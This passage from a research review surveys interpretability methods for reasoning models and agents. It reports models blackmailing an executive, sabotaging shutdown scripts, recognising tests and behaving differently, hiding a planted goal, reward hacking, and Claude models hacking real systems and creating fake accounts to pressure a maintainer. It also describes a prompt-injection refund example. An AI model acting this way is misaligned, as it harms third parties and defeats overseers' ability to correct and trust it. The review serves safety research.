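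An effect of 0.45 is the total effect of one sentence in one chain, compared with what the model would otherwise have written there. It doesn't show how the network came to write the sentence or how later passes used it. A small effect can also be misleading, because the model may write the same idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore remove an idea each time it returns and count the attempts needed to keep it out, a number they call resilience. They then measure the effect on the outcome in continuations where the idea never reappears.

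Macar and colleagues applied this method to a test scenario in which models blackmail an executive who plans to shut them down. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. They do not treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since a motive could be present in the activations without appearing in the text.

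They also found that handwritten replacement sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern changed the rate of blackmail only slightly. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating the behaviour. Models often ignored or overrode text that didn't fit their own reasoning. Experiments with handwritten edits can therefore underestimate the importance of a chain of thought.

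Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where the hinted answer was wrong. They selected 40 chains that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the first part of each chain after the same question without the hint, and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the pasted part got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. Models that had seen a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. A search for the one sentence where the reasoning went wrong would fail here, because the hint had slightly biased many sentences.

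Some methods use less compute by keeping the chain fixed. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each part of the chain raises the probability of the text that follows. The number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of parts, and the model doesn't have to write thousands of new continuations. In tests on four reasoning models, the estimates matched the models' behaviour better than those of alternative methods. But methods that keep the chain fixed can't show how the reasoning would have continued if a sentence had been different.

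Bogdan and colleagues also tested dependencies inside the model by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. These scores agreed only modestly with the resampling results (the average rank correlation was 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement). *ReasoningFlow* (2026) repeated the analysis on two 32-billion-parameter models and compared the scores with a map of which steps logically build on which. The scores predicted the links no better than a rule that picked the nearest earlier steps. The logic a reader sees in a chain may therefore differ from the dependencies inside the model, though blocking attention also puts the model in an unnatural state.

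### What reasoning training changes

If plans and moments of doubt matter so much, it helps to know where the model learned to produce them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their base models, which had learned to predict text but had no reasoning training yet. They sorted a reasoning model's sentences into categories, such as checking a result, using small SAEs with 5 to 15 dictionary items in the versions they selected. For each category, they trained a vector that steers the base model towards that kind of step.

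They then combined the two models into a hybrid. When both predicted the same next token, the hybrid used it. Otherwise, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the matching vector steered the base model, which produced the token. The reasoning model therefore controlled when a skill was used, but the skill itself had to come from the base model.

Success is measured by how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model the hybrid closes. On one set of school maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, the reasoning model 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid closed about 94% of the gap. Across three sets of maths problems, the average was about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. Steering affected only about 5 to 12% of tokens. With randomly chosen categories,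 the two models tested closed only 20 to 28% of the gap.

For four models trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, the average was only 11%. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have taught models when to use skills they already had, while imitation seems to have taught them new skills. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what imitation teaches. The four models with high scores all come from a single family, the tests cover only mathematics, and the hybrid needs the reasoning model's guidance throughout. The result still helps researchers choose what to explain, because it points to the moments when a model switches from one kind of step to another.

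### Reasoning in vectors

Resampling works on sentences, so it needs a chain of thought that people can read. In conference slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues warn that this opportunity may soon disappear. Latent reasoning models do some or all of their intermediate work in vectors. In a design called Coconut, the model feeds its last-layer activation straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token, and does this a fixed number of times before it answers in words. CODI, a related design, passes the vector through a small extra network first. Because no random choice occurs between these steps, researchers can calculate gradients through them, but they have no text to read.

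Small models of this kind have been fairly easy to interpret. In December 2025, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a one-billion-parameter CODI model in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* One problem asked how large a team of 3 becomes after it recruits 5 new members and each member then recruits 2 more people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24. The researchers applied the model's final matrix to its activations to see which tokens they most resembled. The third of six reasoning vectors most resembled 8, and the fifth most resembled 16.

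They then replaced these vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate values as the original and fell when they didn't. Replacing the fifth vector this way also led to the answer expected from the new value more often than replacing it with a random vector did, though not in most cases.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested Coconut and CODI on a wider range of problems. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any of their reasoning vectors, so an account of how they searched for solutions in those vectors would have explained a process that their answers rarely depended on. On arithmetic, where the vectors did matter, a search found a complete correct solution in them for 65 to 93% of correct answers and 24 to 36% of wrong ones.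 It found solutions to unrelated problems only 2 to 8% of the time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stress that finding a solution in the vectors doesn't prove that the model used it.

Other results differ on what the vectors contain. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) examines whether they hold several possible lines of reasoning at once, a different meaning of "superposition" from the one used for features. A language model fine-tuned with Coconut did not reason step by step in its vectors, but one trained from scratch showed signs of keeping several next steps open. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) studied models with up to 8 billion parameters and concluded that the vectors represent meaningful steps and that researchers can steer them. The answer may depend on the task and the training, so findings from one design may not apply to another.

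Coconut and CODI also learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble written steps. Cywinski and colleagues expect that models trained only with rewards could develop representations that are much harder to read.

Some newer models already do more computation between readable steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), from Google DeepMind, examines a diffusion language model that appears at first to do 28.6 times as much serial computation between interpretable states as a comparable Gemma 4 model. It can also reason out of order, since any token may change in any round of refinement. Even so, its outputs were about as useful for monitoring as Gemma 4's in tests.

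The issue reached commercial models in September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, calls the technique "recurrent depth". In published designs of this type, a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. If a 50-layer model ran all its layers four times, it would do about 400 serial steps between tokens instead of 100. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

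DeepMind's team considers it a high priority to find a replacement for readable reasoning, such as a way to translate the vectors back into language. But it notes that nobody knows which of today's latent models resemble the ones companies will eventually use.

### Agents on long tasks

An agent calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, so part of each step's input comes from websites, files or other people. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund causes the harm, but the agent made the decision a step earlier. As *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out, the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that did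 most to cause it.

Language models do poorly when asked to read the record of a failed task and identify the step that caused the failure. The best accuracy at identifying the step on the Who&When benchmark is about 14%. Several teams therefore change a step and run the rest of the task again, which applies resampling to actions. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model write several corrected versions of a step and counts the step as a cause of the failure if at least one of them makes the task succeed.

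Researchers using that rule can blame too many steps. Suppose an agent would succeed by luck in 20% of reruns, and researchers try five corrections with one rerun each. There is a 67% chance that at least one rerun will succeed, even if the corrections make no difference. A good correction late in a task may also repair an earlier mistake, so its success doesn't show that the late step caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids mistaking luck for an effect by estimating how a change shifts the whole distribution of outcomes. Reruns also require a safe copy of the environment, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

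These methods treat the model as a black box. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) shows why it is hard to add activation patching. The study concerns agents that try to use web page elements that do not exist. To create pairs of runs for comparison, the researchers removed the option the agent had originally chosen. Only 38% of these removals made the agent invent an element. One step later, the two runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs. The pages they had reached also differed, with an average word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. With runs this different, an activation from one has no clear counterpart in the other.

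Patching is still possible at the step where the researchers make the change, since both runs have the same history up to that point. Researchers could use reruns to find an influential decision, save the agent's exact state there, and study only the few forward passes that produced it. DeepMind's team suggests a similar combination for chains of thought, but considers picking those passes without losing important information an open problem. This plan would also miss failures like the one caused by the professor's hint, where the influence builds up over many steps.

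## Can interpretability tell misalignment from a mistake?

If an AI agent adds a security hole to important monitoring code, it may have misunderstood the task, or it may have weakened the monitoring on purpose. Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses this example to ask whether a model that did something harmful was "scheming" or just "confused". Developers can fix a misunderstanding and move on, but scheming would justify raising the alarm, and whoever raises it will need evidence strong enough to persuade others to act.

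### Why a specific charge is easier to prove

The team aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". To support a charge about one incident, researchers have to explain only that incident, which they can often rerun with changes. To show that a model is safe in general, they would have to rule out every harmful tendency in every situation, including untested ones.

Passing tests can't distinguish misalignment from a mistake. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At a million uses a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day, and the limit only applies to uses that resemble the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how many claims a general argument needs. Its case about misaligned models in high-stakes settings rests on eight, including the claim that severe, unnoticed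 misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. That claim needs four supporting claims of its own.

Even a narrow claim of misalignment can be hard to prove. DeepMind's team points out that there may be no conclusive evidence if a model misbehaves rarely and avoids detection. Researchers also don't know how well words from human psychology, such as "intent" and "belief", apply to models. One way around this is to turn each explanation into a prediction. If a model misunderstood its instructions, clearer ones should end the behaviour, but if it was protecting itself, the behaviour should persist, especially when the threat grows.

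### Shutdown resistance

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* applied this approach to a result from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. Palisade had found that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

In DeepMind's version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro works through maths problems by repeatedly running a command called next_task, and has to submit its answers at the end. On the third call, the model gets a warning that the next call will shut the machine down. If it obeys by making that call, it can't submit its answers. The researchers counted only an immediate next call as compliance, so a model that looked around first and then made the call counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times.

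| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

In the second version, the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's permission to run, which looks like self-defence. But whenever it failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its task or save its progress. The clarified instructions also ended the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

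In 33% of the failures in the first version and 89% in the second, the model's reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Some runs may therefore show how Gemini handles a puzzle rather than how it would react to a real threat.

The researchers showed that the experiment provides little evidence of a survival drive by reading the reasoning and changing the prompt, without examining any activations. They don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, or claim that their instructions would work everywhere. Palisade's own clarified prompts had not eliminated the resistance, and DeepMind found that they also worked less well in its version. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which behaviour again depended on the wording. Models were less likely to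 obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that, even with the clearer prompt, the model may have reasoned that staying on would help it reach its goal, then given more weight to an explicit order. The commenter added that developers can't write an order against every harmful action that would help a model reach its goal. A member of the team replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency to stay on, and that the first is enough to explain the results. The commenter rejected the distinction because a more capable model could apply the same reasoning to many more tasks.

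Later experiments did not settle the matter. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that self-preserving behaviour almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left out this emphasis, and Gemini 3 Flash still sometimes disabled a mechanism for shutting down another model with which it had a history of positive interactions. This makes conflicting instructions a less obvious explanation for the behaviour in their experiments.

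### When a model recognises the test

Clarifying a prompt does not help when the model behaves well because it has recognised a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure this effect using the model's internals. One set of tests consisted of 100 honeypots, artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave for its own benefit. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But in over 80% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 said that the scenario looked like a test.

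The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They then steered the model against each direction as it responded.

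| Test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | 0% | 0 to 9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Steering against ten random SAE features never caused misbehaviour in the honeypots, so the result was not just the effect of disturbing the model. The 8 to 9% at the top of the range is the highest result from 14 directions, most of which gave between 1 and 5% or none. Picking the highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate an effect, so this figure is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it thought a situation was real. With 100 prompts, a measured rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4 to 15%, which includes Sonnet 4's 11%. The sabotage test gives clearer evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had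 improved on Sonnet 4.

Steering could also have changed something besides the model's recognition of tests. In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has leaked company techniques and can delete the evidence. Without steering, it refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of testing, it deleted them without writing any reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the model may have taken every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering may have impaired its reasoning. A steering direction might also combine recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, though nothing in the labels or the paired prompts suggested this.

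To see whether the features matter without steering, the researchers sampled ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier snapshot of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among responses that did not mention a test, four of the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so they could explain only a small part of its natural variation.

None of this amounts to scheming. In longer simulated conversations, steering mostly made the model comply with harmful instructions rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles.

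The transcripts alone had shown that Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Interpretability also let researchers steer the model to change that recognition and measure the effect, including in responses that did not mention a test. The main alternative is to build more realistic tests, which Anthropic also recommends. DeepMind's team expects more realistic tests to help only for a while, because models will learn to recognise them too. The team values steering because it fails for different reasons.

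A harder check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports training model organisms that act differently under evaluation. Researchers can compare the behaviour that steering produces in these models with the behaviour they trained into them.

More recent system cards measure how often recognition of a test appears to matter. In Anthropic's procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of recognition inside the model were connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognising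 a test changed the model's behaviour. The 43% doesn't show whether, or by how much, the model would have acted worse if it had taken the scenarios for real. The steering results for Sonnet 4.5, though flawed, addressed that question directly.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing narrows the search for the cause of a new behaviour to the parts of a model that changed. DeepMind's team also wants to use it to find out what a safety technique taught a model.

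To choose some of the directions for the steering experiment, Anthropic ran the same prompts through an early and a final snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and ranked SAE features by how much their average activation had risen. On the honeypots, the feature for "fake or suspicious content" rose most. On scenarios that tempt the model to commit blackmail, a feature for rationalism and AI safety ranked second. Activations changed little on ordinary documents and a lot on random chat questions, though mostly in features related to conversation formatting.

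The comparison also found that features for harmful, "mystical"-sounding AI characters and for descriptions of misaligned AI became less active on the honeypots. The same training therefore seems to have made the model less inclined to misbehave as well as better at recognising tests. When the researchers used steering to suppress this recognition in both snapshots, misbehaviour rose more in the earlier one, in some cases exceeding Sonnet 4's rate. This supports the view that later training improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

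Another form of diffing uses only a model's output scores. Logit diff amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath described at Goodfire in 2025, exaggerates the difference between two models as they write:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

With α = 0, this is the new model. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and "test" scores 4 points below the alternative in the old model and 2 points below it in the new one. Its probability is then about 2% in the old model and 12% in the new. With α = 1, the amplified gap is −2 + (−2 − (−4)) = 0, so the probability rises to 50%. A tendency that would otherwise take many samples to notice can then appear in a few.

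When Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model's responses identified honeypots as tests more often and earlier on. The model also became blunter, sometimes opening by offering a "reality check", which may be an exaggerated result of training it not to flatter users. The researchers found the change in test recognition this way without looking at activations. From SAE features, they got further candidates for steering that they had not specified in advance. Neither comparison alone shows that a change caused a behaviour, so the steering was necessary.

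### Searching for a planted goal

In all these studies, nobody knows for certain why the model acted as it did. Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a goal in a model so that the right answer would be known. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes the exercise. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. If a reward model gave higher scores to answers with longer lists, for example, a model with this goal would write longer lists whether or not they helped the user. The team also trained the model not to reveal the goal.

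Other teams then audited the model without knowing its goal. They could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Several teams identified both the goal and the specific biases, but their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

A team that finds documents about the biases in the training data already has a strong clue, so it is hard to credit the interpretability tools with the result. A better test is to withhold the training data. In the benchmark by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents with natural language autoencoders could still succeed without it, which is better evidence that examining a model's internals helps.

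Planted goals may nonetheless be a poor guide to goals that arise by accident. A planted goal usually comes from a small set of training examples that all promote it. Training on them may produce a concentrated change that model diffing can find, and there may also be documents that describe the goal. An accidental goal could come from millions of unremarkable examples, and no document would need to mention it. It could also appear only in some situations and share its mechanisms with useful skills.

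A real motive could also be easier to find than a planted one. Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal its goal, whereas a real model might state its motive openly in its reasoning, as Gemini did in the shutdown study. A planted trait may also be shallow. DeepMind's team points to Stewart Slocum's work on whether models really believe false facts that researchers trained into them, and the same question applies to planted goals.

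No study has established how well success on planted traits predicts success on natural ones. DeepMind's team is most excited about studying normal models, including misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. It accepts model organisms when researchers need a specific property. A compromise would be to train models in realistic ways that are likely to produce a bad trait as a side effect, without telling the auditors the results.

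### What a deception probe learns

A probe for deception seems like a direct way to answer DeepMind's question. Researchers would train it on examples of deceptive and honest behaviour, then apply it to the incident. Such probes could also monitor deployed systems using little compute.

The problem is finding the examples. Whether a sentence is in French is visible in the text, but whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model represented as true and what it was trying to achieve. This is exactly what the researchers want the probe to tell them. Each substitute for known cases of deception separates the two groups in some other way too:

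| Examples of "deception" | What the probe might detect instead |
|---|---|
| Lies that a prompt told the model to tell | Obedience to an instruction, or playing a role |
| False answers to factual questions | Ignorance or error |
| Answers from a model trained to hide something | Traces of that training |
| Real incidents that people judged deceptive | Deception clumsy enough for people to notice |

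High accuracy on new examples of the same kind doesn't solve this, because those examples contain the same confusion. If every lie in the training and test sets is role-play, a probe that detects role-play perfectly would score 100% but could miss every lie the model told for its own reasons. DeepMind's team calls work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues a good proof of concept and cites a first set of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues, but it has found significant conceptual issues with naive approaches.

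A probe can also fail because a model no longer represents its behaviour as wrong. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* (2026) cites research from FAR AI in which training a model to reward hack changed its activations so that it stopped representing reward hacking as deception. Some of these models described reward hacking as desirable when asked. The post suggests that something similar may happen in leading commercial models. If so, a probe could read a model's activations correctly and still miss harmful behaviour, because the model would not represent that behaviour as deceptive.

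Researchers could reduce the circularity by testing a probe on cases where two explanations make different predictions. For example, they could give a model a private reason to lie without asking it to, check separately that it has the correct information, and see whether it gives false answers only when they benefit it. This pattern would be stronger evidence of deception than a false answer alone, but the model might still use a different representation when it lies for other reasons.

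### The cyber incidents of 2026

Real incidents gave these methods a harder test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. According to Forkast, the company first described the problem as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still blamed poor operational security but added two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

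Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers a fourth case that the first search missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the assessment used resampled transcripts and analysis of activations, among other evidence. Anthropic also agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation.

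In the best-documented case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) challenged Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

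In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the obvious innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. They recreated the incident in a simulated environment at AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other companies, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

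Motivated reasoning describes these findings better than "scheming" or "confused" does. The model did not appear to follow a secret plan, since it was trying to complete its assigned task. But an honest misunderstanding should weaken when evidence contradicts it, and the model's answers suggest that it could identify the harm when asked. However, an answer to a direct question may not match what the model represented during the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

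Recording a model's internals while it acts can help with that reservation. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. This makes simple ignorance of the rules less likely. But the finding is about the model's behaviour in Anthropic's tests, not the AISI runs, and a model can recognise that an action breaks a rule without having a hidden goal.

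*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A feature for avoiding suspicion could be active because the model is trying to avoid suspicion, or because it is reading about someone else who is. To separate these cases, Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features contributed to the model's output, though confirming a feature's role would still require an intervention.

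In the AISI case, the most specific published evidence about motive comes from rerunning the situation and asking questions, which anyone with access to the model could do. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. The steering method used on Sonnet 4.5 could help settle this. Researchers would suppress a newer model's recognition of tests, put it in a replica of the incident and count the attacks, with random directions as a control. If attacks returned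 only when recognition was suppressed, at least part of the improvement probably came from noticing the test. If attacks stayed rare, that would be evidence for training, provided researchers could show that the steering had removed the recognition itself and not just the model's remarks about it.

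## How much of the research can AI do?

Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features. A person who spent five minutes on each, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 1,400 years and would still not know how the features work together. Barez and colleagues warn that what they call the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow. Sharkey and colleagues, Google DeepMind's team and Martian therefore treat automation as a separate research question.

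AI can help label individual parts of a network, put the content of an activation into words, and plan and run experiments. The more of this work it takes over, the harder it is for a person to check the results.

### Labelling neurons and features

A language model can label a neuron or an SAE feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. To score the label, another model uses it to predict the neuron's or feature's activations on new text, and the researcher compares these predictions with the real activations. OpenAI scored neurons this way in 2023.

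Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that people still decide which experiments to run, and the AI only does the analysis. The agents in Goodfire's neuron study, however, also ran their own experiments.

### Asking questions about an activation

Activation Oracles answer questions about a whole activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the target model to accept activations as part of its prompt. Suppose a researcher has recorded three activation vectors from layer 18 while the target model read a film review. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, three placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds one recorded vector at each placeholder:

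h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the recorded vector, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. If h has length 40 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to a fifth of its length before adding it. Vectors from different layers are therefore added at the same strength relative to the oracle's own activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

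- questions about the target model's system prompt, such as what tone it asked for
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the text that the activations came from

Any text can supply examples of the last kind, which made up more than half of the total. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one GPU.

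The main tests used models fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one, the target model plays Taboo, giving hints about a word it never states. The researchers recorded activations on prompts that did not contain the word and asked the oracle to name it.

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The secret word in Taboo | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
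| A hidden instruction that the model was following | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Facts about fictional people, trained into open models | About 14% | About 5% for an oracle without training |

The oracles weren't trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so the results show that they can extract information that isn't in the prompt. But they missed the Taboo word about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often guess, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

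### Plausible answers that are not in the activations

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the released oracles on Qwen3 models during reasoning. When the model was counting ways to arrange plates, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the answer mentioned the number of eggs laid by two hens. In one test, about half of the answers were vague or generic, for example that the model was uncertain about its calculations.

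Even a correct answer may not come from the model's internal state. An oracle that has learned to predict nearby tokens can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, a problem called text inversion. If the text just mentioned modular arithmetic, a reader could guess from the text alone that "the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic". An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. On politically sensitive subjects that the Chinese target models lied about, the oracle did at least as well without activations as with them.

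To rule out text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues created cases with the same words but different internal states. They gave the target model either a complete puzzle or a version with a necessary fact missing. They then took neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to" from its reasoning about the complete puzzle and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete one. The oracle received only the activations for these phrases. When asked whether the model was missing information, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs. It reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing. The test would be more conclusive with evidence that the activations for those few words encoded whether a fact was missing.

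In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) traced some of these faults to the training data. To build a new dataset, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this dataset and several smaller changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Its score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

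They also found that some tests had underrated the original oracle. On one task, it answered "No" to nearly everything and was right 50% of the time, but its relative scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two groups fairly well (AUROC 0.83).

An easy way to filter out guesses is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight responses agree. On Taboo, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. In 1,000 cases, the oracle would give about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. But the filter can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time. In one of the tests by Jakkli and colleagues, the oracle predicted that the model was about to write "10" whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

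### Verbalisers that receive no question

One reason to prefer natural language autoencoders is that they describe an activation without being asked a specific question, which can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both the half that writes the descriptions and the half that reconstructs activations from them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, because otherwise the early descriptions were nonsense. They then trained for accurate reconstruction, which made the descriptions more informative but left the rate of false claims about the text roughly the same.

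Some patterns help readers judge which of the autoencoder's claims are likely to be false. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also true more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim.

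Descriptions with such faults can still suggest where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before any plausible cue, such as the word "vodka", had appeared in the prompt. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

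Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) later adapted the method to compare models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of its Taboo version and described the difference in words, which recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which aims to reduce invented content, also uses a verbaliser that receives no question.

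### Agents that run experiments

Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 could repeat what experts had done. They gave it the components of six published circuits and asked what each component did. In each round, the agent wrote three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them, such as patching an activation or viewing a head's attention pattern. It used about 14 tool calls per component. Its descriptions often matched the published ones, but were not consistently better than those the same model wrote in a single attempt from a fixed set of results.

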